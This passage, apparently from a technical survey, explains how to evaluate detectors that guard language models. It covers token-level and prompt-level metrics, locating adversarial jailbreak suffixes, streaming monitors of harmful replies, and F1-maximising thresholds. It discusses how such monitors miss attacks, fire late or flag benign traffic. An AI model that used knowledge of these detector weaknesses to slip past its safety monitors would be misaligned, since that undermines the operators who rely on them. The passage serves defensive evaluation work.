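| Token recall | Share of the span's tokens that the detector flags | 10 / 20 = 0.50 |
| Token F1 | Harmonic mean of token precision and token recall | 20 / 31 = 0.65 |
| Token FPR | Share of tokens outside the span that the detector flags | 1 / 80 = 1.3% |
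| In-span share | Share of alarms inside the span, with each unbroken run of flagged tokens as one alarm | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |
| Alarms before the onset | Number of alarms that start before the span | 1 |
| Detection delay | Tokens from the onset to the first alarm at or after it | 86 − 81 = 5 |

Token AUROC needs scores but no threshold. It is the probability that a random token from a labelled span scores higher than a random token from outside any span.

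The in-span share can be computed over flagged tokens, runs of tokens (as in the table), or whole prompts. It equals token precision when computed over flagged tokens. In the example, the share is 0.91 by tokens and 0.50 by runs.

The five-token delay would not occur in a system that stops at the first alarm, because that system would have stopped at token 60 and never reached token 86. Reporting only delays after the onset hides such early stops. A median delay also leaves out missed attacks, so a detector that catches only the obvious attacks can have a very short median delay.

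Pooling the tokens of all texts gives long texts more weight. Suppose nine attacks have 20-token suffixes and a tenth has a 1,000-token suffix. A detector that flags the whole long suffix and misses the other nine has a pooled token recall of 85% but an average recall per attack of 10%.

### Which measure suits which use

An operator who blocks every flagged prompt needs only the prompt-level rates. The alarm's position may help a human reviewer, but it doesn't change what happens to the prompt.

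An operator who wants to cut out the suffix and answer the rest needs to measure both token precision and token recall, because low recall leaves part of the suffix in the prompt and low precision removes part of the user's question. Even when both are high, the remaining suffix tokens may be enough for the attack to work, so the evaluator has to run the model on the trimmed prompts to check.

The important measures for a detector that stops replies mid-stream are its delay, the alarms it raises before the harmful content begins, and the share of safe replies it stops. Token recall is of little use here. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a streaming monitor that ends a reply once it has flagged a set number of tokens, which they set to four using validation data. The harmful replies in their dataset contain an average of about 136 words labelled harmful,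 so a monitor that correctly flagged the first four and then stopped the reply would have a recall of about 3%.

Requiring more flagged tokens makes the monitor raise fewer alarms. As Li and colleagues increased the required number from one to ten, precision over whole replies rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

They also report that the monitor needs to read only the first 18% of a reply's tokens on average. That figure measures how much text the monitor reads, not its delay after the reply turns harmful. Stopping at 18% is late if the reply turns harmful after 5% of its tokens, but early if it turns harmful halfway through.

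### How the ranking can reverse

An example test set has ten attacks and ten benign prompts, each 100 tokens long. The last 20 tokens of every attack are an adversarial suffix, so the set contains 200 adversarial tokens and 1,800 others. Detector A flags one suffix token in every attack. Detector B flags the whole suffix in seven attacks and nothing in the other three. Neither detector flags any other tokens.

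| Detector | Attacks caught | Prompt F1 | Suffix tokens flagged | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 10 of 200 | 0.095 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0.82 | 140 of 200 | 0.82 |

Detector A works perfectly for blocking prompts but is useless for cutting out suffixes. Detector B can completely remove seven of the ten suffixes but misses the other three attacks. Someone who chose a blocking filter by token F1 would pick Detector B, even though Detector A is better at blocking.

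False alarm rates can differ even more between the two ways of counting. Suppose Detector B also flags one token in every benign prompt. Its token FPR is 10 / 1,800, or 0.56%, but its prompt-level FPR is 100%. Token F1 barely changes, from 0.82 to 0.80, while prompt F1 drops from 0.82 to 0.52. If all ten false positives were in one benign prompt, the token FPR would be the same, but the prompt-level FPR would be 10%. A low token FPR is therefore not evidence that a detector flags few benign prompts.

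### Where CPD Online raises its alarms

Suffix attacks can be labeled exactly without extra work, because whoever appends a suffix knows where it starts and how long it is. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recorded both for all their attacks, then checked where CPD Online and windowed perplexity raised alarms on LLaMA-2-7B, with each detector set to the threshold that gave it the best F1.

The prompts that set off each detector fall into four categories. An attack counts as "before" if the detector fires only before the suffix, "in-suffix" if it fires inside the suffix but not before it, and "before+in" if it fires in both. Flagged benign prompts form the fourth category. For CPD Online, 79.6% of flagged prompts were "in-suffix", compared with 17.0% to 46.3% for windowed perplexity, depending on the window length.

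These percentages depend on both the share of flagged prompts that are attacks and where the alarms fall within those attacks. CPD Online never fired before a suffix, so its 79.6% is its precision, which depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 4.2%, with the same TPR and FPR, about 14% of flagged prompts would count as "in-suffix", although the detector would locate suffixes just as well.

Leaving out the benign prompts isolates the question of location. The last three columns below are recalculated as shares of flagged attacks only.

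| Detector | In-suffix, all flagged prompts | Before | Before+in | In-suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 79.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Perplexity, 1-token window | 46.3% | 2.7% | 21.2% | 76.2% |
| Perplexity, 5-token window | 39.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity, 10-token window | 24.0% | 0% | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| Perplexity, 15-token window | 38.7% | 0% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Perplexity, 20-token window | 17.0% | 0% | 69.1% | 30.9% |

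CPD Online still leads, with 100% compared to 31% to 76% for the others. But the categories apply differently to windows and single tokens. If a window starts before the onset and ends after it, an alarm there counts as "before+in", even if the suffix tokens alone raised the average. When 20-token windows are placed end to end, 19 of the 20 possible onset positions come after a window's first token, so the window spans the onset. CPD Online assigns each alarm to a single token, which cannot span the onset.

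The one-token window is the fairest comparison with CPD Online, since neither method's alarms can straddle the onset of the suffix. The one-token window fired on the request before the suffix in about 24% of the attacks it caught, and CPD Online did so in none. CPD Online is therefore better for locating the suffix, though by less than the published percentages suggest. The methods hardly differ in whether their alarms overlap the suffix at all, since every version of windowed perplexity fired on at least part of it in 97% or more of the attacks it caught.

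CPD Online's cumulative sum probably helps it here, because a short request gives the sum few tokens in which to reach the threshold. The categories don't measure how close an alarm is to the onset, so an alarm on the last token of a suffix counts as much as one on the first. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report the same pattern when they set the thresholds for an FPR of about 10%.

Suffix labels are also limited, because they mark the optimised text rather than the harmful text. In this benchmark, the request before the suffix is itself malicious, so a guard model that reacted to it would fall in the "before" category even though it had good reason to raise an alarm. Attacks that rewrite the whole request have no suffix to label.

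### Labels for harmful replies

The start of the harmful part of a model's reply isn't known in advance and has to be found. The easiest way to label the tokens is to give each one the label of its sentence or reply. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, point out that this makes the labels very noisy, because unsafe sentences are full of neutral words such as "are" and "the". They start training their probe on these copied labels and gradually correct them, moving each token's label towards the class, safe or unsafe, whose typical internal state is closer to the token's own.

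To test the result, two people labelled every token in 30 prompt-reply pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They labelled the first unsafe token in a sentence and every token after it in that sentence as unsafe. ShieldHead reached a token F1 of 84.7%, only 6.1 points more than a detector that flagged every token would have scored, because 1,745 of the 2,694 tokens were unsafe. GPT-4 reached 73.6%, but it had to label words because it did not keep to the token boundaries. Xuan and colleagues left out 29 sentences in which the number of GPT-4's labels did not match the number of words.

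Hand labelling is too slow for large datasets. Li and colleagues produced word labels for FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompt-reply pairs, with a partly automatic method:

1. A language model splits each reply into sentences and labels each sentence as harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers keep only replies whose sentence labels fit the label of the whole reply. A harmful reply must have at least one harmful sentence, and a benign reply must have none.
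3. In each harmful sentence, a program marks content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. All other words count as benign.
4. Each token takes the label of the word it belongs to.

In harmful replies to harmful prompts, this method marks 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words. Li and colleagues had first tried two other methods, but found neither reliable enough when they looked through the results. One marked tokens whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to make the text harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted words.

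They also trained a monitor on each kind of label. The average of its F1 scores on harmful and benign replies was 89.9 with the probability method, 92.8 with the deletion method and 97.9 with content words. These scores are for whole replies, so they show that content-word labels are useful for training a monitor, but not that the labels mark the right words.

The labels can also distort token-level results. A detector whose score stays high throughout a harmful sentence gets a true positive for each noun and a false positive for each preposition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss aspects of harm that depend on meaning and context.

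Ant Group researchers inspected FineHarm's labels by hand for the *SingProbe Technical Report* (August 2026) and found substantial noise, though they give no error rate. They also object in principle to labelling single tokens, because harm often comes from how words combine, and a token on its own may have no stable label.

*HaloGuard 2.0* and the SingProbe paper both point out that most unsafe replies in existing datasets turn harmful near the beginning. This is also true of FineHarm. Li and colleagues found that its harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the replies, but the first one still comes near the start of most replies.

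### SingStreamBench and its six tiers

SingProbe introduces SingStreamBench to avoid both problems. It divides each reply into sentences and has a language model, Kimi-K2.6, label the first sentence as safe or unsafe, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on. Labelling stops at the first unsafe label, and the start of the newly added sentence becomes the onset. The model thus judges each sentence in context, and no token needs its own label.

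The benchmark has six tiers, which vary what comes before the harmful part:

| Tier | Prompt | Reply | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe refusal | Whether an unsafe prompt alone sets off the detector |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, safe continuation | Whether a safe opening sets it off |
| 3 | Original | Safe background or disclaimer, then unsafe text | Whether the opening delays detection |
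| 4 | Original with background text in front | Original unsafe reply | Whether a complex prompt confuses the detector |
| 5 | One unsafe question among safe ones | Safe answers, then unsafe text | Both difficulties together |

Tiers 1 and 2 contain only safe replies, so a detector that has learned to react to dangerous questions will raise false alarms in tier 1. An ordinary benchmark might have counted those alarms as correct. The main version has 210 hand-checked examples, and a larger version has 2,428.

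These labels are still approximate. If a 30-token sentence turns harmful only in its last five tokens, the onset is labeled at its first token, and a detector that reacts at the right moment gets 25 false negatives. Everything after the onset counts as unsafe, including a harmless closing paragraph. In tier 3, a language model wrote the safe opening and the researchers put it in front of an existing reply. A change of style at the join might help a detector find the onset, and a reply written in one go would not have that clue.

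### Four training methods on one base model

The SingProbe paper uses these datasets to compare four ways of training a probe. All four probes have the same design, training data and base model (Ling-3.0-flash), so the differences come from the training method.

The simplest method, called Vanilla, gives every token position in a reply equal weight. The second reproduces the softmax-weighted training of Constitutional Classifiers++, or CC++. The third, Kelp, is the streaming detector that Garg and colleagues also used for comparison. The fourth, SingProbe's own, resembles CC++ but keeps the weights nearly equal until the probe's scores have spread out, because high scores early in training are mostly noise.

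The researchers measured each probe twice, with a response-level AUROC based on the highest score in each reply and with token-level AUROC.

| Test data and AUROC | Vanilla | CC++ | Kelp | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingStreamBench, per response | 0.9676 | 0.9880 | 0.9936 | 0.9922 |
| SingStreamBench, per token | 0.9175 | 0.9533 | 0.9090 | 0.9599 |
| Larger version, per response | 0.9600 | 0.9790 | 0.9844 | 0.9778 |
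| Larger version, per token | 0.9043 | 0.9344 | 0.8981 | 0.9294 |
| FineHarm, per response | 0.9940 | 0.9956 | 0.9955 | 0.9961 |
| FineHarm, per token | 0.9467 | 0.9557 | 0.9509 | 0.9549 |
| Average, per response | 0.9739 | 0.9875 | 0.9912 | 0.9887 |
| Average, per token | 0.9228 | 0.9478 | 0.9193 | 0.9481 |

Kelp has the best average per response (0.9912) but the worst per token (0.9193). The reproduced CC++ method scores slightly lower than Kelp per response (0.9875) and much higher per token (0.9478).

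For example, an unsafe reply and a safe reply might each have four tokens, with the last two tokens of the unsafe reply being harmful.

| Detector | Unsafe reply, safe part | Unsafe reply, harmful part | Safe reply | Response AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Y | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

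Detector X scores the unsafe reply high from the start. This doesn't hurt its response-level result, because only the maximum score counts and the reply is unsafe. At the token level, the two high scores in the safe part of the reply are errors, and every comparison between them and the harmful tokens counts against the detector. Detector Y scores the harmful part correctly but gives one token in the safe reply a high score. That score determines the response-level result but affects only one of the six safe tokens in the token-level result.

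Kelp's figures fit the pattern of Detector X. Its token-level result is the lowest of the four on both versions of SingStreamBench, where many unsafe replies have a long safe opening. On FineHarm, the four token-level results are within 0.009 of each other, and Kelp is ahead of Vanilla. The average makes the difference look more general than it is, because two of the three results it combines come from SingStreamBench.

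Vanilla also does much worse per token than CC++ and SingProbe, probably because its equal weights raise the scores of safe openings. Softmax weighting is meant to avoid this problem.

The report's data don't show whether SingProbe's method improves on CC++. Its average token-level lead is 0.0003, and it is ahead on the 210 hand-checked examples but behind CC++ on both larger datasets.

### How soon a streaming detector reacts

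*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) directly measured when alarms fire, which AUROC doesn't capture. It compared three streaming detectors on the small model Qwen3-0.6B: the existing Qwen3Guard-Stream, an existing SingProbe probe, and the paper's own detector, ToRA. ToRA reuses the model's upper layers with a small set of added weights.

The test used 813 unsafe replies from Qwen3GuardTest, which marks the first unsafe sentence in each. The researchers set every threshold so that at most 5%, or at most 1%, of a separate set of safe replies would raise an alarm. They counted a reply as detected if the detector fired anywhere in it, and as an exact hit if the first alarm fell inside the marked sentence.

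| Limit on safe replies flagged | Detector | Detected | Exact hits | Median delay (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 |
| 5% | SingProbe | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 |
| 5% | ToRA | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 |
| 1% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 |
| 1% | SingProbe | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 |
| 1% | ToRA | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 |

At the 1% limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream detects slightly more replies than ToRA but has fewer exact hits and takes twice as long. Either is suitable for reviewing finished replies, but ToRA is the better choice for stopping harmful text before a user reads much of it.

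An alarm can come too early or too late to fall within the marked sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised an alarm outside the sentence in 7.6% of the replies at the 5% limit and 17.7% at the 1% limit. A stricter threshold can only delay the first alarm, so the increase must come from alarms raised after the sentence ended. Part of the delay comes from Qwen3Guard-Stream's decision rule, which requires two unsafe tokens in a row, while ToRA requires only one.

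Zibakhsh and colleagues also varied how they trained ToRA. With labels only at the end of each prompt and reply, it detected 19.9% of the unsafe replies at the 5% limit. Adding labels at 128 positions inside each reply raised this to 83.5%. F1 on finished replies stayed near 81.5 in both cases because it uses only the score at the last token, so a developer who checked only finished replies would have missed the difference. Training with only the end labels did not hold down scores at earlier positions, as with Doda's last-token probes. Stray high scores there would force the threshold up, which probably explains the low detection rate.

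The added labels used another detector to find the onset, and marked tokens before it as safe and tokens after it as unsafe. In a single trial run without these onsets, ToRA detected 85.0% of the replies, about as many as with them, but the median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. The detection rate alone would not have shown this difference either.

Qwen3Guard-Stream supplied the onsets, and its developers also produced the test set, so ToRA may have learned their idea of where harm begins. The order changes on SingStreamBench, where SingProbe has a response-level AUROC of 98.6 (out of 100), Qwen3Guard-Stream 94.5 and ToRA 92.8. Zibakhsh and colleagues note that the language model that labelled the onsets in SingStreamBench also labelled training data for SingProbe. Each detector may have an advantage on labels that resemble the ones it learned from, and measuring that advantage would require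 a test set from an independent source.

### When an early alarm is not a mistake

Token-level measures count every alarm before the onset of harmful content as an error. This can be too harsh on a streaming detector, because the earlier part of a reply may already indicate that harmful content will follow.

SingProbe tested this with 500 prompts, each followed by the safe opening of a reply. The probe scored the last token of each opening, and the model then continued the reply eight times from that point. Another guard model judged the continuations. About 2% became unsafe after the openings with the lowest scores and 43% after those with the highest, compared with 12% overall.

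A high score on a safe opening therefore helps predict whether the continuation will be unsafe, even though it lowers token AUROC. But 57% of the continuations in the highest-scoring group stayed safe, so a detector that stopped replies at that point would have cut off more safe replies than unsafe ones.

An evaluator can tell useful early alarms from false ones by counting alarms separately for replies that later turn harmful and replies that stay safe. SingStreamBench allows this comparison because its tier 2 takes safe openings from the benchmark's other examples and continues them safely. If a detector fires equally often on the openings in both groups, the operator still has to decide whether stopping the harmful replies is worth losing the safe ones.

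## Setting the threshold that maximises F1

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared CPD Online with windowed perplexity by setting each detector's threshold to maximise its F1 over whole prompts. This is a common choice because it needs only a set of labelled prompts and their scores. The threshold depends heavily on how many of those prompts are attacks, and a weak detector can end up flagging nearly every prompt.

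### The procedure

1. Divide the labelled prompts into equal parts, called folds, each with the same mix of attacks and benign prompts.
2. Set one fold aside. On the others, compute F1 at every candidate threshold and keep the threshold with the highest F1.
3. Apply that threshold to the fold set aside and record the F1 there.
4. Repeat until every fold has served once as the test, then report the mean and standard deviation of the results.

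F1 changes only when the threshold passes a prompt's score, so the scores themselves can serve as the candidates. If three attacks score 9, 6 and 3 and three benign prompts score 7, 2 and 1, the sweep looks like this:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
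| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |

The best threshold is 3. A threshold of 2.5 would make the same decisions on these six prompts but perhaps not on new ones, so the evaluator needs a rule for ties. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026), a study of heart-valve diagnosis, takes the smallest of the tied thresholds because missing a case is the greater worry in screening. It also warns that in small samples the chosen threshold may vary between folds.

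The separate test fold is necessary because the threshold that did best on one sample did so partly by luck. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used five folds of about 405 prompts, each with the same mix of attack types. This produces five thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so an operator can take their median or repeat the sweep on all the data.

### Reasons to use it

Maximising F1 gives one number per detector and a rule for choosing the threshold that anyone with the same data can repeat. It also makes it possible to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. A perplexity of 200 and a cumulative sum of 4 have no common unit, but the best F1 of each detector can be compared directly.

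Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 requires no estimate of how harmful a missed attack or a false alarm would be. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls it a pragmatic choice when the impact of the different errors is unknown. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) accepts that picking a winner among competing systems sometimes requires a single measure, although it considers precision and recall more informative when reported separately.

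### Half the best achievable F1

Lipton and colleagues also showed that when the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the detector can reach. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of the prompts with a score of 0.3 are attacks.

The reason is visible in the formula. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged prompts plus the number of attacks, so

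F1 = 2TP / (flagged + attacks)

Flagging one more prompt, with probability p of being an attack, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction. Flagging the prompt therefore raises F1 if 2p > F1, or p > F1/2.

The threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the detector can achieve. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, and it is lower for worse detectors. A detector whose best F1 is 0.82 should flag every prompt with at least a 41% chance of being an attack, and one whose best F1 is 0.2 should flag every prompt with at least a 10% chance.

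These thresholds imply a trade-off between the two errors, even though nobody chose one. Flagging at 41% makes sense if a missed attack is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and flagging at 10% makes sense if it is nine times as bad. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cost-based decisions, where the ratio depends only on the costs and not on how well the classifier works. Maximising F1 gives false alarms less weight when the detector is poor, although an operator has no obvious reason to care less about them in that case.

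The decision on one prompt also depends on the other prompts in the data. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where all the other items have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same item counts as negative.

The half-F1 rule gives the right threshold only if the scores are calibrated, and the usual check for calibration can be misleading. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Prompt-Guard-2, a prompt-injection detector from Meta, on 60 documents with harmful instructions planted in them and 778 without. Its calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual share of attacks, was only 0.062, even though the attacks had an average score of only about 0.09. Attacks made up 7% of the documents, so even a detector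 that scored every document 0 would have had an error of just 0.07.

Perplexities and cumulative sums are not probabilities at all, so for those detectors an evaluator has to find the threshold by sweeping.

### When the best threshold flags everything

A detector that flags every prompt has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

| Share of attacks in the data | F1 from flagging everything |
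|---|---|
| 4.2% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 73% | 0.84 |

Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging every item yields a higher expected F1 than flagging any smaller number chosen at random. The F1-maximising threshold for a useless detector therefore blocks all traffic.

Global perplexity comes very close to this case in the perplexity-matched benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models, and its F1 was 0.67 on every one, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero, which is the score for flagging everything on a balanced set. Measuring F1 from 0 would make global perplexity look close to CPD Online, which scored 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B. Measured from 0.67, CPD Online covers about 45% of the distance to a perfect score, the best windowed perplexity about 21%, and global perplexity none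 of it.

F1 can stay high despite so many false alarms because it leaves out the true negatives. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper about language models used as judges, also objects that a judge can do poorly on negative cases and still have a high F1.

This can happen even when a detector isn't useless. It happened to windowed perplexity in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's separate test with high-perplexity benign prompts on LLaMA-2-7B, which used 724 attacks and between 765 and 790 benign prompts. They reset each threshold to maximise F1. The F1 values below are calculated from their rates.

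| Benign perplexity relative to attacks | CPD Online, TPR / FPR | F1 | Windowed perplexity (15 tokens), TPR / FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.84 / 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Twice | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Three times | 0.84 / 0.18 | 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.66 |

In the last row, the threshold that maximises F1 for windowed perplexity flags 99% of the benign prompts. Its F1 is 0.66, compared with 0.65 for flagging every prompt. The AUROC is 0.67, so the scores do carry some information about which prompts are attacks. A stricter threshold would have caught some of the attacks with far fewer false alarms, and an operator might have found it useful alongside other checks. The sweep did not select such a threshold because its F1 would have been lower.

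This is hard to see from F1 alone, which drops by only 0.03 between the second and third rows while the FPR doubles from 0.49 to 0.99.

Windowed perplexity's F1 fell less sharply when Alshaalan and Rodrigues raised the perplexity of the benign prompts on their main benchmark. Averaged over the six models, with the best window for each, it fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while CPD Online's F1 stayed at about 0.82. In both experiments the threshold changed with the data, so neither shows how a detector would perform if it kept its old threshold while its traffic changed.

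When attacks are rare, the sweep can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a useless detector scores 5,000 prompts, of which 50 are attacks. Flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.020. If the highest-scoring prompt happens to be an attack, flagging only that prompt gives 0.039, so the sweep would choose a threshold that flags almost nothing. Lipton and colleagues calculate that, at a prevalence of 1%, this kind of accident can determine the threshold in samples of up to about 10,000. In their simulations with useless scores, the chosen thresholds shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as positives became rarer, even with a million examples per run.

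### How F1 depends on the share of attacks

Unlike TPR and FPR, F1 changes with the share of attacks in the data. With r benign prompts for every attack,

F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + r·FPR)

For CPD Online's operating point on LLaMA-2-7B, with the same 1,012 benign prompts but fewer attacks, F1 changes as follows:

| Attacks | Share of attacks | F1 at TPR 0.85 and FPR 0.22 | F1 from flagging everything |
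|---|---|---|---|
| 1,012 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 312 | 24% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. False alarms stay at 223 while there are fewer attacks to catch, so precision falls and F1 falls with it. Two F1 scores are therefore comparable only if they come from data with the same share of attacks or are recalculated for the same share. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) recalculates them with a "calibrated F1", which uses a stated prevalence in the formula instead of the test data's.

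The threshold that maximises F1 also changes with prevalence. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that on a plot of TPR against FPR, all points with the same F1 lie on a straight line whose slope depends on prevalence. The slope is how many points of TPR a detector must gain for each extra point of FPR to keep F1 from falling. It is about 0.7 for an F1 of 0.82 on balanced data, and about 2 at the same operating point with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. The threshold that was best on the balanced set is therefore too low for the second set, because raising it would remove enough false alarms to make up for the extra misses.

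F1 also weights precision and recall equally. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) calculates that, under one set of assumptions about how classifiers' results are distributed, equal weighting is the best compromise only when about 38% of items are positive.

### Attacks that the threshold was not set on

An operator will face types of attack that were not in the data used to set the threshold. To simulate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out each of their five attack types in turn. They chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the other four types and the benign prompts, then measured F1 on the omitted type and the benign prompts.

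CPD Online's F1 averaged 0.47 over the six models and five types, compared with about 0.81 in the ordinary test. With the slack k set to −0.5 instead of 0, F1 was 0.51 and the AUROC was 0.90. The detector still seems to rank prompts well, and most of the drop in F1 has a simpler cause than the threshold failing on unfamiliar attacks.

The five types contain 200, 200, 312, 100 and 200 attacks, so each test had far fewer attacks than benign prompts. If CPD Online had kept its TPR of 0.85 and FPR of 0.22 on every type, its F1 would have been 0.57 on the three types with 200 attacks, 0.66 on the type with 312 and 0.42 on the type with 100, for an average of 0.56. Class balance alone would therefore have lowered F1 from about 0.82 to 0.56, and only the remaining drop, from 0.56 to 0.47, could be due to the attacks being unseen. This is a rough estimate, because it applies the rates from LLaMA-2-7B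 to all six models and assumes that every type is equally easy to detect.

The remaining drop could come from a lower TPR or a higher FPR. A TPR of 0.67 with an unchanged FPR would give an average F1 of 0.47, and so would an FPR of 0.33 with an unchanged TPR. The detector would miss twice as many attacks in the first case and wrongly flag 50% more harmless users in the second. Reporting the TPR and FPR for each missing type would show which rate changed.

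With k = −0.5, CPD Online's average F1 was 0.03 higher than that of the best windowed perplexity, but its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the tests. With k = 0, the best windowed perplexity averaged 0.48, slightly above CPD Online's 0.47. Class balance affects both detectors equally, so it does not explain why CPD Online lost its lead. The comparison somewhat favours windowed perplexity, because the researchers picked its best window separately for each test.

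The AUROC of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems, because CPD Online has no training stage. Leaving out a type of attack changes the threshold but none of the scores, so the AUROC would have been the same if the type had been included. For a trained detector, leaving out data changes the scores too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts, then repeated the training with one dataset left out each time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

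The test also seems to use the same benign prompts to set the threshold and to measure F1, so it covers new attacks but not new benign prompts. An operator could set the threshold on benign prompts alone, as Tehabsim and colleagues do, so that it doesn't depend on which attacks are available.

### A threshold for prompts is not a threshold for tokens

The sweep scores a threshold only by which prompts set off an alarm, so thresholds that flag the same prompts at different tokens get the same F1. Suppose an adversarial suffix has 40 tokens and raises CPD Online's running sum by 0.5 per token, from 0 to 20. If no benign prompt has a sum above 4, every threshold above 4 and up to 20 gives a perfect prompt-level F1.

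| Threshold | First alarm | Suffix tokens flagged | Prompt F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10th suffix token | 31 of 40 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 40th suffix token | 1 of 40 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

A user who wants to cut out the suffix would need the lower threshold, but one who only blocks prompts might prefer a threshold in the middle, which leaves some room for unusual benign prompts and weaker attacks. An evaluator who needs alarms at the right place in the prompt has to sweep thresholds using a token-level measure, such as token F1 or delay, and report the resulting prompt-level rates.

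Alshaalan and Rodrigues report where the alarms fall at two thresholds: the one with the best prompt-level F1, and a stricter one that flags about 10% of benign prompts. On LLaMA-2-7B, the first produces 223 false alarms in 1,012 benign prompts and the second about 101. The stricter threshold's TPR must be no higher than about 0.77, because otherwise its F1 would exceed 0.82, the highest in the sweep. The stricter threshold therefore halves the false alarms but lowers the TPR by at least 8 points from the 0.85 reached at the best-F1 threshold.

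Alshaalan and Rodrigues found the 10% threshold by sweeping over the full benchmark, without a held-out fold. They therefore used the same prompts to set the threshold and to show that the detector met it.

### Adding a limit on false alarms

An evaluator can rule out thresholds that flag most benign prompts by capping the FPR. Goehausen and Sousa do this in *GATE AI* (2026) for Gate, their company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. They criticise other evaluations for tuning the threshold separately on each dataset and for not disclosing operating points. Across 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, they use a single threshold, the one with the highest F1 among those that flag at most 1% of benign prompts. They chose 1% because, by their account, users start to ignore or bypass a detector that raises false alarms more often than that.

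They also report the threshold with the highest F1 and no cap:

| Threshold | F1 | Precision | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with FPR of at most 1% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Highest F1 without a cap | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 4.2% |

The cap cuts the false alarms to a quarter and lowers F1 by 1.3 points. The cap, rather than F1, also largely determines the threshold. The best threshold without a cap exceeds the limit, so the best one with a cap sits at the limit and catches as many attacks as a 1% false-alarm rate allows. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector that reads a model's internal states, states a rule of this kind: miss as few attacks as possible while flagging less than 0.1% of benign validation prompts. It adds that the FPR on new data may differ.

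The uncapped threshold has the higher F1 only because the test data contains so many attacks. Goehausen and Sousa report a chance-level F1 of 84.44%, which a detector that flags every prompt would have if 73% of the prompts were attacks. If 10% of the prompts were attacks and the TPR and FPR stayed the same, the capped threshold would have an F1 of 93% and the uncapped one 84%.

The chance-level figure comes from a test in which they randomly shuffled the labels to confirm that Gate had not simply memorised individual prompts. They describe scoring Gate's existing decisions against the shuffled labels, but Gate flags a little over 70% of the prompts, so that would have given an F1 of a little over 70%. The reported 84.44% fits a detector that flags everything, which is what choosing a new threshold to maximise F1 on the shuffled labels would produce. Either way, Gate's F1 of 97.4% is 13 points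 above the score from flagging everything.

Goehausen and Sousa give two accounts of how they chose the capped threshold. In one, they searched over the predictions for the test folds, so the same prompts set the threshold and produced the results. In the other, they used separate validation data. The difference is probably small with a single threshold and roughly 3,260 benign prompts, but it affects whether the 1.0% is a test result or just the limit they imposed.

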